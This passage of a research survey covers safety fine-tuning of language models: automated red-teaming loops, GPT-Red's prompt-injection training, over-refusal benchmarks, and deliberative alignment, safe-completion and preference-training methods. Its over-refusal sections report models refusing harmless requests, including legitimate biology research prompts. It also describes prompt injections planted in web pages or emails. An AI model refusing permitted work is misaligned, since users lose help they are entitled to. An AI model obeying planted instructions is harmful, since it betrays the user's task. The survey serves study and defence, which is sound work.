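| Held-out prompts written by people | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| The attacker's newest prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The first row shows a fall of 85%. However, the same scorer had also selected the training answers, so the target had learned to satisfy it. Human annotators found that violations on the same test fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a little more than half. This is a large improvement, and the human figure is probably the better estimate.

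Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because the attacker no longer produced enough successful prompts to train on. They suspected that further progress would need human testers or other kinds of attack. At that point, 8% of answers to the human-written prompts were still harmful. Helpfulness on ordinary requests fell by 3 to 4% between the first and fourth rounds. The helpfulness tests did not include harmless requests designed to look harmful, which Bianchi and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B refused too often.

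*AutoRed* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on 2,000 machine-written adversarial prompts and 7,000 general instructions, and reports a 25.2% decline in attack success on an outside test set. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge along with the attacker and the target, because a fixed judge may gradually get worse at identifying the target's real weaknesses.

In the largest published example, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained an attacking model against a group of defending models, using about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on one of its production models. Most of the attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions planted in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker earned a reward when a planted instruction worked, and the defenders earned one for ignoring it and finishing the user's task.

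Reinforcement learning removes step 5, because it scores whatever the model does and doesn't need a written answer for the model to imitate. Rewarding defenders for finishing the task also discourages them from stopping at the first sign of trouble. Using several defenders helped with the "invisible" problem, because in early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

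OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of attacks by how often they succeeded, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some task datasets and all of agentic coding from training. In these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked each model afresh, and fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded.

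### Scoring prompts by how often they fail

In most of these studies, an input counts as a failure if a single response is bad, but Gupta and colleagues sampled each prompt many times. Their method also needs no attacking model, so every step of the loop is easy to follow.

They drew 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 rollouts for each from Llama 3 8B Instruct, for a total of 320,000 responses. Three judge models labelled every response, and the majority decided. The score of a prompt $p$, which the paper calls its harmful rate, is

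$$\text{hr}(p) = \frac{\text{number of rollouts the majority labels harmful}}{K}, \qquad K = 64$$

A prompt with 6 harmful rollouts out of 64 scores 6/64, or 9.4%.

Only prompts with a rate strictly between 0 and 1 are usable, because there must be both a harmful rollout to correct and a safe one to use as the desired answer. Of the 5,000 prompts, 2,607 never drew a harmful response, 5 always did, and 2,388 remained. For each remaining prompt, Gupta and colleagues picked a safe rollout at random as the desired answer. The prompt that scored 9.4% had 58 safe rollouts to choose from.

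They then sorted the 2,388 prompts from hardest to easiest and used LoRA to fine-tune the model on the harder half (1,194 prompts) in about 120 weight updates. The cutoff was a failure rate of about 9.4%, so the example prompt would be among the last included. Below the cutoff, the model had failed three times or fewer on most prompts, and exactly once on 39% of them.

Even 64 rollouts give only a rough estimate of how often a prompt fails. Six failures in 64 are compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 19%, so many prompts near the cutoff could have landed on either side. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 53% chance of no failures in 64 rollouts, so some of the 2,607 apparently safe prompts probably fail occasionally. If the judging panel mislabelled 1% of safe responses, a prompt that never fails would have a 47% chance of being flagged at least once. Some prompts with one recorded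 failure may therefore never have failed, which is another reason to leave out the easiest half.

### What the training did

The researchers compared this recipe with several others. One used a random half of the 2,388 prompts instead of the hardest half. Two more alternated the harmful prompts one for one with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training), such as an elaborate role-play with an innocent request at the end. The control run used the same number of plain harmless prompts and the model's own answers to them. These are the results for the 8B model:

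| Training data | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Control: plain harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

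The model trained on the hardest half was much safer, but it had learned to refuse a style of writing, and few people would want to use it.

Mixing harmless lookalikes into the training data reduced refusals of lookalikes from 83.8% to 49.0%, but raised harmful responses from 2.1% to 5.1%. For every 100 disguised harmful requests and 100 harmless lookalikes, training on the hardest half prevents about 9 harmful responses compared with the starting model and adds about 61 wrongful refusals, or 6.5 for each harmful response prevented. Training on the hardest half plus lookalikes prevents about 6 and adds about 27, or 4.2 for each. Training on a random half plus lookalikes adds 2.1 wrongful refusals for each harmful response prevented, but prevents fewer than 4 harmful responses. The best choice depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a wrongful refusal, and on how many of each kind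 of request the model receives.

In the control run, fine-tuning the 8B model on plain harmless prompts slightly increased the rate of harmful responses, so the drop seen after training on harmful prompts came from those prompts and their safe answers. Fine-tuning on harmless prompts does account for some of the over-refusal, since it raised refusals of lookalikes by 10 points, compared with 61 points after training on the hardest half. On the smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, the control run alone cut harmful responses from 20.1% to 11.8%, so some of the fall to 1.1% after training on its hardest prompts may have little to do with those prompts.

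Choosing the hardest prompts helped only modestly. Without mixing, the hardest half beat the random half by one point on the 8B model and was slightly worse on the 3B model. With mixing, the hardest half was about three points better on both, but the models also refused many more lookalikes (49.0% against 30.0% for the 8B model). Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier prompts in the random half may teach the model to make finer distinctions.

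The two training sets in this comparison also overlap heavily, because about half of any random selection will come from the hardest half. The model had also failed at least once in 64 rollouts on every prompt in both sets. The study has no training run on unfiltered WildJailbreak prompts, so it doesn't show whether the filtering was worth 320,000 rollouts.

The benefits of the mixed recipe vary between tests. In Gupta and colleagues' results for the 8B model on WildGuardMix, another collection of adversarial prompts, the starting model's rate of harmful responses was 3.2%, and training on the hardest half cut it to 0.3%. With mixing, the rate went back up to 2.9% for the hardest half and 4.4% for the random half. These figures don't support their claim that harmful responses stay well below the starting model's rate on all three of their safety tests.

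The 2.1% may also understate how often the model still fails. For the final tests, the researchers turned off random sampling, so the model always chose its most likely next token and gave one response per prompt. A prompt that fails in 9.4% of rollouts would probably pass such a test. The result shows that the model's default response is now safe on nearly all of these prompts, but it doesn't show how many still produce failures when the model samples normally, as it did during the search. The judges on the panel had also selected the training answers, and in MART that arrangement overstated the improvement.

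### What the loop cannot find

The loop corrects only failures found in step 1, and the people who design the search largely decide what those will be. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises in which people or models had tried to provoke harmful output. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to several hundred words. Some asked for any bad behaviour, while others named one risk, such as cybersecurity.

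Feffer and colleagues tested how instructions affect attacks by keeping the attacking model and its method fixed and changing only the instructions, over 22,500 attacks on five models. Very broad and very specific instructions drew more harmful responses than those in between. Instructions with examples of harm were associated with more successful attacks, and instructions that defined harm were associated with fewer. Two teams testing the same model with the same tools could therefore collect different training data if their instructions differed. Xu and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect with human testers, when bots gave more unsafe replies after workers were advised to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing.

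Language and format limit a search in the same way. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) found up to 195% more safety failures, or almost three times as many, in non-English conversations than in the usual tests with single English prompts, although the comparison changes both the language and the length of the exchange. In the house example, a search using single English questions might find the failure on "How do I get her to sign the house over?" but miss one in a Spanish conversation where the mother's confusion comes up ten messages before the request for a letter.

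The judge also limits which failures are found. Perez and colleagues point out that a classifier for hate speech won't detect misinformation. If the search produces a kind of harm that the judge can't detect, step 4 discards it.

For some inputs, the search succeeds but step 5 fails because the model never gives a usable answer. This happened with only 5 of the 5,000 prompts for the 8B model and 8 for the 3B model, but both models had already been through safety training, and a model with less of it will have more such prompts. In its first round, MART produced too few good answers, so Ge and colleagues put a safety instruction in front of the prompts, collected the better answers, and trained the model to give them without the instruction. They dropped the instruction in later rounds, when it tended to make the answers overcautious. In the last round they sampled several answers per prompt,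 which gives a model that usually answers badly more chances to produce a good answer. Gupta and colleagues propose having a stronger model write the missing answers and the target model reword them. A person could also write them, as in PALMS.

There may be more of these prompts than the count of 5 suggests. If the model always responds harmfully to a prompt and the panel of judges catches 95% of harmful responses, the panel will mislabel about 3 of the 64 rollouts as "safe" on average. The prompt then looks usable, and the software picks one of those rollouts as the desired answer, so training reinforces the harm it was supposed to remove. This is most likely at the top of the list, where safe rollouts are rarest. For the 8B model, 115 prompts had harmful rates of 80% or more, and a person could read the desired answers for all of them in a few hours.

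The harmless prompts used for mixing have the same gap. Gupta and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt and discarded the prompts that the model refused all four times, about 9% of the total. The model refused in 17.5% of responses overall. If those refusals had been spread evenly, the model would have refused only about one prompt in a thousand all four times, so the refusals must be concentrated on particular prompts. The method therefore leaves out the harmless requests that the model most needs to learn to answer.

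## What should the example answer say?

Example answers are hardest to choose when the same request could come from an honest user or a dangerous one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The user may be preparing a licensed fireworks display or building a bomb.

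A developer could train on any of four kinds of answer:

- a flat refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that";
- a refusal with an explanation, which adds that the figures could help someone set off an explosive;
- a partial answer, like the one GPT-5 gave, which withheld the figures, pointed to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template with no numbers in it;
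- an answer that reasons from a written policy, in which the model first works out what the rule on explosives requires and then replies in one of the other ways, or in full if the rule allows it.

OpenAI had trained an earlier model, o3, either to comply in full or to refuse. Given two versions of the fireworks request, both for the same information, o3 supplied the complete calculation when the wording was neutral and flatly refused when the user began with "Tell me how to light" the charge.

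### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Over-refusal follows from the same loss that makes training on examples work. Suppose the word "shoot" appears in $r$ training inputs that end in a refusal and in $a$ inputs that end in a full answer. If a model used only that word to choose between refusing and answering, its loss would be lowest at

$$p(\text{refuse} \mid \text{shoot}) = \frac{r}{r+a}$$

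With 40 refusals and no full answers, the best probability of refusal is 1 and the loss on this choice is zero, so using the rest of the sentence can't lower the loss. If the developer adds 40 harmless requests about shooting photographs or basketballs, all answered in full, the best probability becomes one half. The loss is then log 2, or about 0.69, on every example, and the model can lower it only by using the rest of the sentence.

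Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, the best-known test for this problem. It has 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some contain a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some ask about violence in a video game, and some are nonsense, such as why white grapes should not have kids. The researchers then changed as few words as possible to make 200 unsafe counterparts, so that a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person. The unsafe questions show whether a model does well on the safe ones only because it answers everything.

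In 2023, Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B with Meta's original system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. The model fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a game. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%, so training was only part of the cause. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions, and nearly all of those were about the private details of fictional characters. It refused all but one of the unsafe questions.

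### Over-refusal in current models

XSTest has become too easy a test to tell the strongest models apart. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) screened six production models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models refused only one to seven of XSTest's 250 safe questions (0.4 to 2.8%). But they refused 15.2 to 45.2% of prompts from *FalseReject* (2025), a newer collection of 16,000 harmless requests that look harmful. Strong models therefore still over-refuse, but developers now need a harder test than XSTest to see it.

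Some XSTest scores also come from models trained on XSTest. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which proposes a remedy for over-refusal, uses XSTest's 250 safe questions for both training and evaluation. Its results on four other tests are better evidence.

Safety and over-refusal still tend to rise together. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused a larger share of harmful prompts also refused more of the harmless borderline ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Over-refusal also varied by subject. On average, the models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination and 3.3% of those about illegal activities.

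Refusing more prompts doesn't always make a model safer, though. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three successive versions of Claude Opus on the same 141 biology research prompts. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had answered, and answered none that 4.6 had refused. The share of harmful prompts refused, minus the share of legitimate prompts refused, fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model on Anthropic's own, broader set of tests.

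Some apparent refusals don't come from the model's training. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 each returned no model-written text for 9.5% of 200 prompts, because the provider's service had blocked the exchange. Better example answers can't fix those cases, and including them makes the refusal rate a less accurate measure of the model's first response.

### Contrast examples

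The most direct remedy is to add contrast examples, which are harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones, each paired with a full answer. For the harmful question about the mother's house, one might be "My mother is 82 and wants to sign the house over to me. How do we do this properly?" This version keeps the mother, her age, the house and the signature, but leaves out the confusion and secrecy that the model should learn to notice.

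Ordinary helpful examples are a poor substitute. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each harmful training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. Before safety training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which seldom refuses anything, refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. It refused all of them after training on refusals alone, and 71% after training on refusals mixed with ordinary helpful examples.

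Xue and colleagues then used the cleaned-up requests as contrast examples. They compared 248 of them with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions, each combined with the same harmful requests and refusals:

| Uncensored Llama 3 | Before training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 contrast examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Hard harmless lookalikes refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
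| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Training on the contrast examples gave far better results on harmless requests but somewhat less safety. The comparison probably exaggerates their advantage. A model that refuses almost every school maths problem has had badly balanced training, and LLaMA 7B kept its general abilities in the earlier experiments that mixed Alpaca instructions with safety examples. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can misjudge more careful answers. The paper says refusals fell below their starting level, but its table shows them above that level on every test listed.

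How closely the contrast examples match the harmful requests seems to matter a lot. When Xue and colleagues used looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details, the share of harmful requests that got through fell from 8% to about 4%, but refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to between 55 and 60%, about as high as with the ordinary instructions. Close matches teach the model a finer distinction, but it gets a few more of the harmful cases wrong.

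Developers can now get contrast examples in bulk. FalseReject's training set comes in two versions of about 15,000 pairs each, one for models that reason before answering and one for models that don't. Gupta and colleagues used the model's own answers instead of writing new ones.

### Explaining without refusing

Changing the wording of the refusals can also reduce over-refusal, even if the inputs stay the same. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took 256 harmful requests and responses from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs dataset and split each response into a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason that followed. They then fine-tuned open models on different arrangements of these parts, always with the same 1,024 ordinary instructions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

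| Example answer to a harmful request | Safe XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason, then refusal | 60% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 5% |

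The improvement came from dropping the stock refusal, or at least moving it to the end. Adding an explanation after the refusal did not help. After training on stock refusals followed by reasons, the model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on reasons alone, it gave step-by-step instructions for the balloon and still answered a question about blowing up a house by warning that this was illegal and dangerous.

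The strangest result is that "Thank you for asking!" caused nearly as much over-refusal as the apology did, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Kim and Kim think that repeated templates encourage a model to rely on surface cues. One plausible mechanism is that a fixed opening commits the model to a response in its first few tokens, before it has written anything about the request. Kim and Kim's measurements fit this, since the model's first token was more predictable after training on stock refusals.

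Kim and Kim also tested the word-count explanation directly. They included the stock refusal only in answers to training requests that contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256, and gave only reasons in the other answers. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, down from 88%, and its answers to questions about drugs and stealing did not change. For "kill", the drop was only from 82% to 76%, or three questions out of 50. The rate fell for all five words they tried, but some of the drops are small enough to be chance.

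Training on reasons alone raised the rate of answers to harmful requests from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral 7B, but it made almost no difference on tests with disguised requests. These models had seen only 1,280 examples after their original training. A commercial chatbot is trained on many more, so a stock phrase in 256 of them might matter less.

### Training a model to reason from a policy

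In the methods above, the model must infer the developer's rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the model the rules directly. OpenAI used this method for its o-series, its first models to reason at length before replying.

OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, with no safety data. It put the relevant policy text $k$ in front of each safety-related request $x$ and had a model write its reasoning $c$ and an answer $y$. A judge model that could see the policy filtered out poor samples. OpenAI then deleted the policy text from the inputs and fine-tuned the model on what was left, with the loss

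$$L = -\log p(c, y \mid x), \qquad (c, y) \text{ sampled from } p(\,\cdot \mid k, x)$$

The reasoning refers to the policy, which the input no longer contains, so the model has to learn the policy's content to predict the reasoning well. (The target model in MART learned to work without a short safety instruction in much the same way.) A round of reinforcement learning followed, with the same judge supplying the reward.

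In one published example, a user encodes a request for payment methods that the police can't trace. The model decodes the request, recalls the rule against helping people evade the law, and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted disguised harmful requests better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer safe XSTest questions. These two measurements should be reported together, but o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training, so the results can't be attributed to that training alone.

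Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, ran a cleaner comparison on small open models. They fine-tuned each model on the same 500 harmful requests with three kinds of answer: a flat refusal, reasoning from detailed rules, or reasoning from a short principle and some example cases. Before training, one automated attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B 44% of the time. The rate fell to 37% with flat refusals, 38% with rules and 30% with cases. Under a second attack, which relies on persuasion, it fell from 19% to 9% with flat refusals, 15% with rules and 12% with cases.

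For Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model, training on flat refusals worked much better than training on either kind of reasoning. The first attack succeeded 51% of the time with flat refusals, compared with 80% for rules and 79% for cases. Flat refusals also reduced helpfulness on XSTest the most. Judging by these results, policy reasoning mainly helps avoid over-refusal and improves safety inconsistently, at least in models of this size.

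Jin and colleagues suspect that long lists of rules encourage a model to match words against the list, for example when a user asks how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. Their method, which adds reinforcement learning on the model's own case-based reasoning, improved safety and reduced over-refusal on XSTest. In "Answer-Then-Check", by Cao, Xu and colleagues, the model drafts an answer in its reasoning and checks the draft before deciding whether to give it. The model then checks an actual answer rather than a guess about the user, but its hidden reasoning may contain the material it withholds.

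### Safe-completions

In deliberative alignment, the model used the policy to decide whether to comply or refuse. In OpenAI's next method, safe-completions, which Yuan and colleagues describe and OpenAI used for GPT-5, the model uses the policy to determine what it can safely say. The fine-tuning examples show three kinds of response: a direct answer when the request is harmless, general guidance without operational detail when the subject is restricted, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives when no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

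The larger change is in the reinforcement learning. One model scores each response for safety, $s$, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for none. Another scores it for helpfulness, $h$, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can help directly by doing what the user asked, or indirectly by offering good alternatives or a well-explained refusal. As an invented example, suppose the full fireworks calculation scores $h = 1$ and $s = 0.1$, a flat refusal scores $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and the partial answer scores $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. The first two get 0.10 each and the partial answer gets 0.60. But a response with $h = 0.9$ and a minor violation, $s = 0.7$, would get 0.63, more than the partial answer. The formula therefore lets a response trade some safety for helpfulness near the boundary, and how much depends on how sharply the safety score falls for small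 violations.

In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, varying only the safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and sampled four responses to each. An automated judge marked each response safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

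In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and ambiguous requests and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones.

The full-point gain comes partly from the scoring. The rubric gives a flat refusal 1, general safety advice 2, and suitable alternatives 3, so a model that replaces flat refusals with redirections gains a point or two by definition. The experiment also had no version trained on refusals with good explanations, so it can't show how much of the gain required the new reward rather than just better refusals.

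Human reviewers provide a useful check because they didn't see OpenAI's policy or this rubric. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer responses that they considered clearly unsafe.

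The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the judge rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. This makes sense, since a model that has learned to leave out detail tends to be vague even when it fails. The controlled safe-completion model did slightly worse than its counterpart on malicious requests for help with illicit acts, which Yuan and colleagues say is probably due to low-severity failures.

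### Who writes the answers

People can write good answers to questions that no existing model handles well, as the clinicians did for ChatGPT. But human writers are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Most of the methods in this section use a model to write the answers.

A stronger model can write example answers quickly and cheaply, but its answers don't always suit the model that learns from them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six open models on policy reasoning written by seven others. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. After Qwen 2.5 14B learned from a weak teacher with 1.5 billion parameters, its general test scores fell by 48 to 57%, presumably because it also picked up the teacher's poorer reasoning.

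The students also kept some of their old behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight responses to each prompt on which a student had failed, and for a significant fraction of those prompts, more than half the responses were safe. They could reduce attack success by about 30% by picking whichever of the eight responses was least like the original model's. This takes eight times the computation and leaves the model itself unchanged.

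The model can also write its own answers, with a judge keeping the good ones. The model already gives its own samples a fairly high probability, so training on them should change its other behavior less than training on answers written by someone else. But the model never writes a good answer to some prompts, and the judge's mistakes go into the training data.

OpenAI points out that deliberative alignment needs no human-written answers. But people still write the policy, and the judge applies it first to the examples and then to the rewards. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour from considering whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing to considering whether the response would make harm materially easier. The model can now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it refuses even general information to a user who announces a plan to blow up a building.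 Another company or a government could reasonably decide both cases differently. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi objects to making this method the main approach to alignment because it teaches obedience to written rules. Anthropic has tried rewriting answers to show ethical reasoning instead.

Reusing answers from an existing dataset makes it harder to tell whose values the model is learning. Kim and Kim, for example, had Llama 3.3 70B rearrange responses that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for Safety-Tuned LLaMAs. A developer who trains on such a dataset teaches the model to refuse the kinds of requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo refused, and may never have read most of the answers.

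## Can the bad answers be used in training too?

Most of the training described so far teaches the model to imitate good answers and discards the bad ones. The bad answers are useful too, because they show exactly what the model should stop writing, which good answers show only indirectly.

In the house example, suppose the model begins with "Before" (the safe sentence) with probability 0.05 and with "Wait" (advice on choosing a moment when the mother is tired) with probability 0.70. All other openings share the remaining 0.25. Supervised fine-tuning then raises "Before" to 0.40. If the other openings shrink in proportion, "Wait" falls only to 0.44. The loss on this token drops from 3.0 to 0.92, but "Wait" is still the most likely opening, so software that always picks the most probable token would give the harmful answer every time.

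### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, identified this weakness while working on a different problem. Their language model kept repeating itself. When it always chose the most probable token, 43% of its word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They added a penalty for unwanted tokens to the usual loss:

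$$L = -\log p(y_{\text{good}}) - \alpha \log\bigl(1 - p(y_{\text{bad}})\bigr)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, "Wait" adds 1.20 to the loss when its probability is 0.70, 0.58 when it is 0.44, and only 0.05 when it is 0.05. The slope of the penalty with respect to the token's raw score is $p(y_{\text{bad}})$, so training pushes the bad token down strongly while it is likely and more weakly as it becomes rare. Reversing the sign of the supervised loss would be much riskier, because that loss would fall without limit as the bad answer's probability approached zero.

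Some of the probability taken from "Wait" goes to tokens other than "Before". Welleck and colleagues' formula for the gradient shows that when $\alpha = 1$ and the bad token's probability is above 0.5, a training step raises the score of every other token. The good token gets an extra increase, and among the rest, the scores of more likely tokens rise faster. If "Tell" opens another harmful answer and has a probability of 0.15, its score rises three times as fast as that of a harmless opening with a probability of 0.05.

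Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, tried to avoid this promotion of other unwanted tokens. For each bad token, their software samples an alternative from the model's own top predictions and trains the model to score the alternative higher. This beat most of the methods they compared it with on three tasks, including safe replies to toxic comments. The method depends on the model having decent alternatives among its top predictions, so if "Tell" is the runner-up to "Wait", the software may well choose it.

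Penalties can also damage fluency. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the method to whole unwanted replies and penalised every token in them. Most words in a harmful reply are ordinary ones the model still needs, such as "your" and "the", so the size of $\alpha$ matters. When Li and colleagues penalised repetition in long answers to questions, repeats fell by 91% and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human text, rose only from 21.0 to 21.4. Perplexity rose clearly only at very high values of $\alpha$. However, penalising repeated words is milder than penalising whole replies, which may harm fluency more than this result suggests.

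### Preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a good and a bad answer to the same input. Its loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where

- $x$ is the input, $y_w$ the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one;
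- $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer;
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, made before this training began;
- $\beta$ is a setting, often around 0.1, that controls how far the model must move from the frozen copy before the loss levels off;
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

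Suppose the frozen copy gives the good answer to the house question a log probability of −50 and the harmful one −42, which makes the harmful answer about 3,000 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, here are the loss at the start and two possible results of training:

| | Good answer | Harmful answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −42 | 0.69 |
| Result A | −47 | −49 | 0.31 |
| Result B | −53 | −55 | 0.31 |

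In result A, the good answer gained 3 and the harmful one lost 7, a difference of 10. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 1, and −log σ(1) is 0.31. In result B the difference is also 10, so the loss is the same, but the good answer is only a twentieth as likely as it was before training.

Result B can happen in practice. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that the probabilities of both answers can fall together, because the loss can keep shrinking as the bad answer's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the good answer's probability. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which nobody has judged. A developer can guard against this by adding the supervised loss on the good answer, which penalises any fall in that answer's probability.

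The search for failing inputs already produces suitable pairs whenever the model gives both safe and harmful responses to the same prompt. The choice of good answer still matters. If it were always a stock refusal, the model could learn to tell good answers from bad ones by their opening words alone, and training would probably encourage the same over-refusal as before.

### Training on harmful answers alone

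Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, tested whether a developer could do without safe answers to harmful requests. They mixed 20,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions and answers with up to 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful response. They generated those responses by fine-tuning the base model on ordinary instructions, after which it would answer harmful requests. They kept the answers that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged.

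The ordinary examples used the supervised loss. For the harmful ones, Lu and colleagues compared two penalties. One was a form of unlikelihood. The other used embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, in which tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar numbers. If $e(w)$ is the embedding of token $w$, scaled to length 1, the penalty for a harmful response $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is

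$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Bigl\| e(y_t) - \sum_{w} p_t(w)\, e(w) \Bigr\|^2$$

The inner sum is the average embedding of the model's possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities $p_t(w)$. Training moves that average away from the harmful token, so it also discourages near-synonyms.

Lu and colleagues applied both penalties to Llama 7B, Llama 13B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also trained models by Bianchi and colleagues' recipe, with safe answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding up their four tests gives the number of harmful responses from Llama 7B to 518 harmful prompts:

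| Harmful requests in training | With safe answers | With harmful answers, unlikelihood | With harmful answers, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 27 | 13 | 1 |
| 300 | 50 | 12 | 4 |
| 100 | 80 | 55 | 5 |

With 100 examples, training with the embedding penalty left 5 harmful responses, while training on the safe answers left 80. For Llama 13B, the counts were similar, at 6 and 75. Most of the difference came from requests for hateful text. Llama 7B's ordinary answers did not get worse. A judge model preferred them to an older OpenAI model's answers 57% of the time, compared with 56% after plain instruction training.

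These numbers are impressive for so few examples, but they count only harmful responses, so a vague or irrelevant reply to a harmful request would pass. The moderation tool used to select the training examples also appears to have scored the results, which would favour a model trained to avoid whatever the tool flags.

The models also learned to over-refuse, although the added safety examples contained no refusals. At a given level of safety, they refused about as many of XSTest's harmless questions as models trained on safe answers. A model can therefore learn to over-refuse without examples of refusals. If training penalises every helpful answer to a request containing "kill", for instance, the model can learn to avoid answering requests with that word. Lu and colleagues go too far in concluding that refusals in the training data don't cause over-refusal, because Kim and Kim changed over-refusal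 substantially by rewording the refusals.

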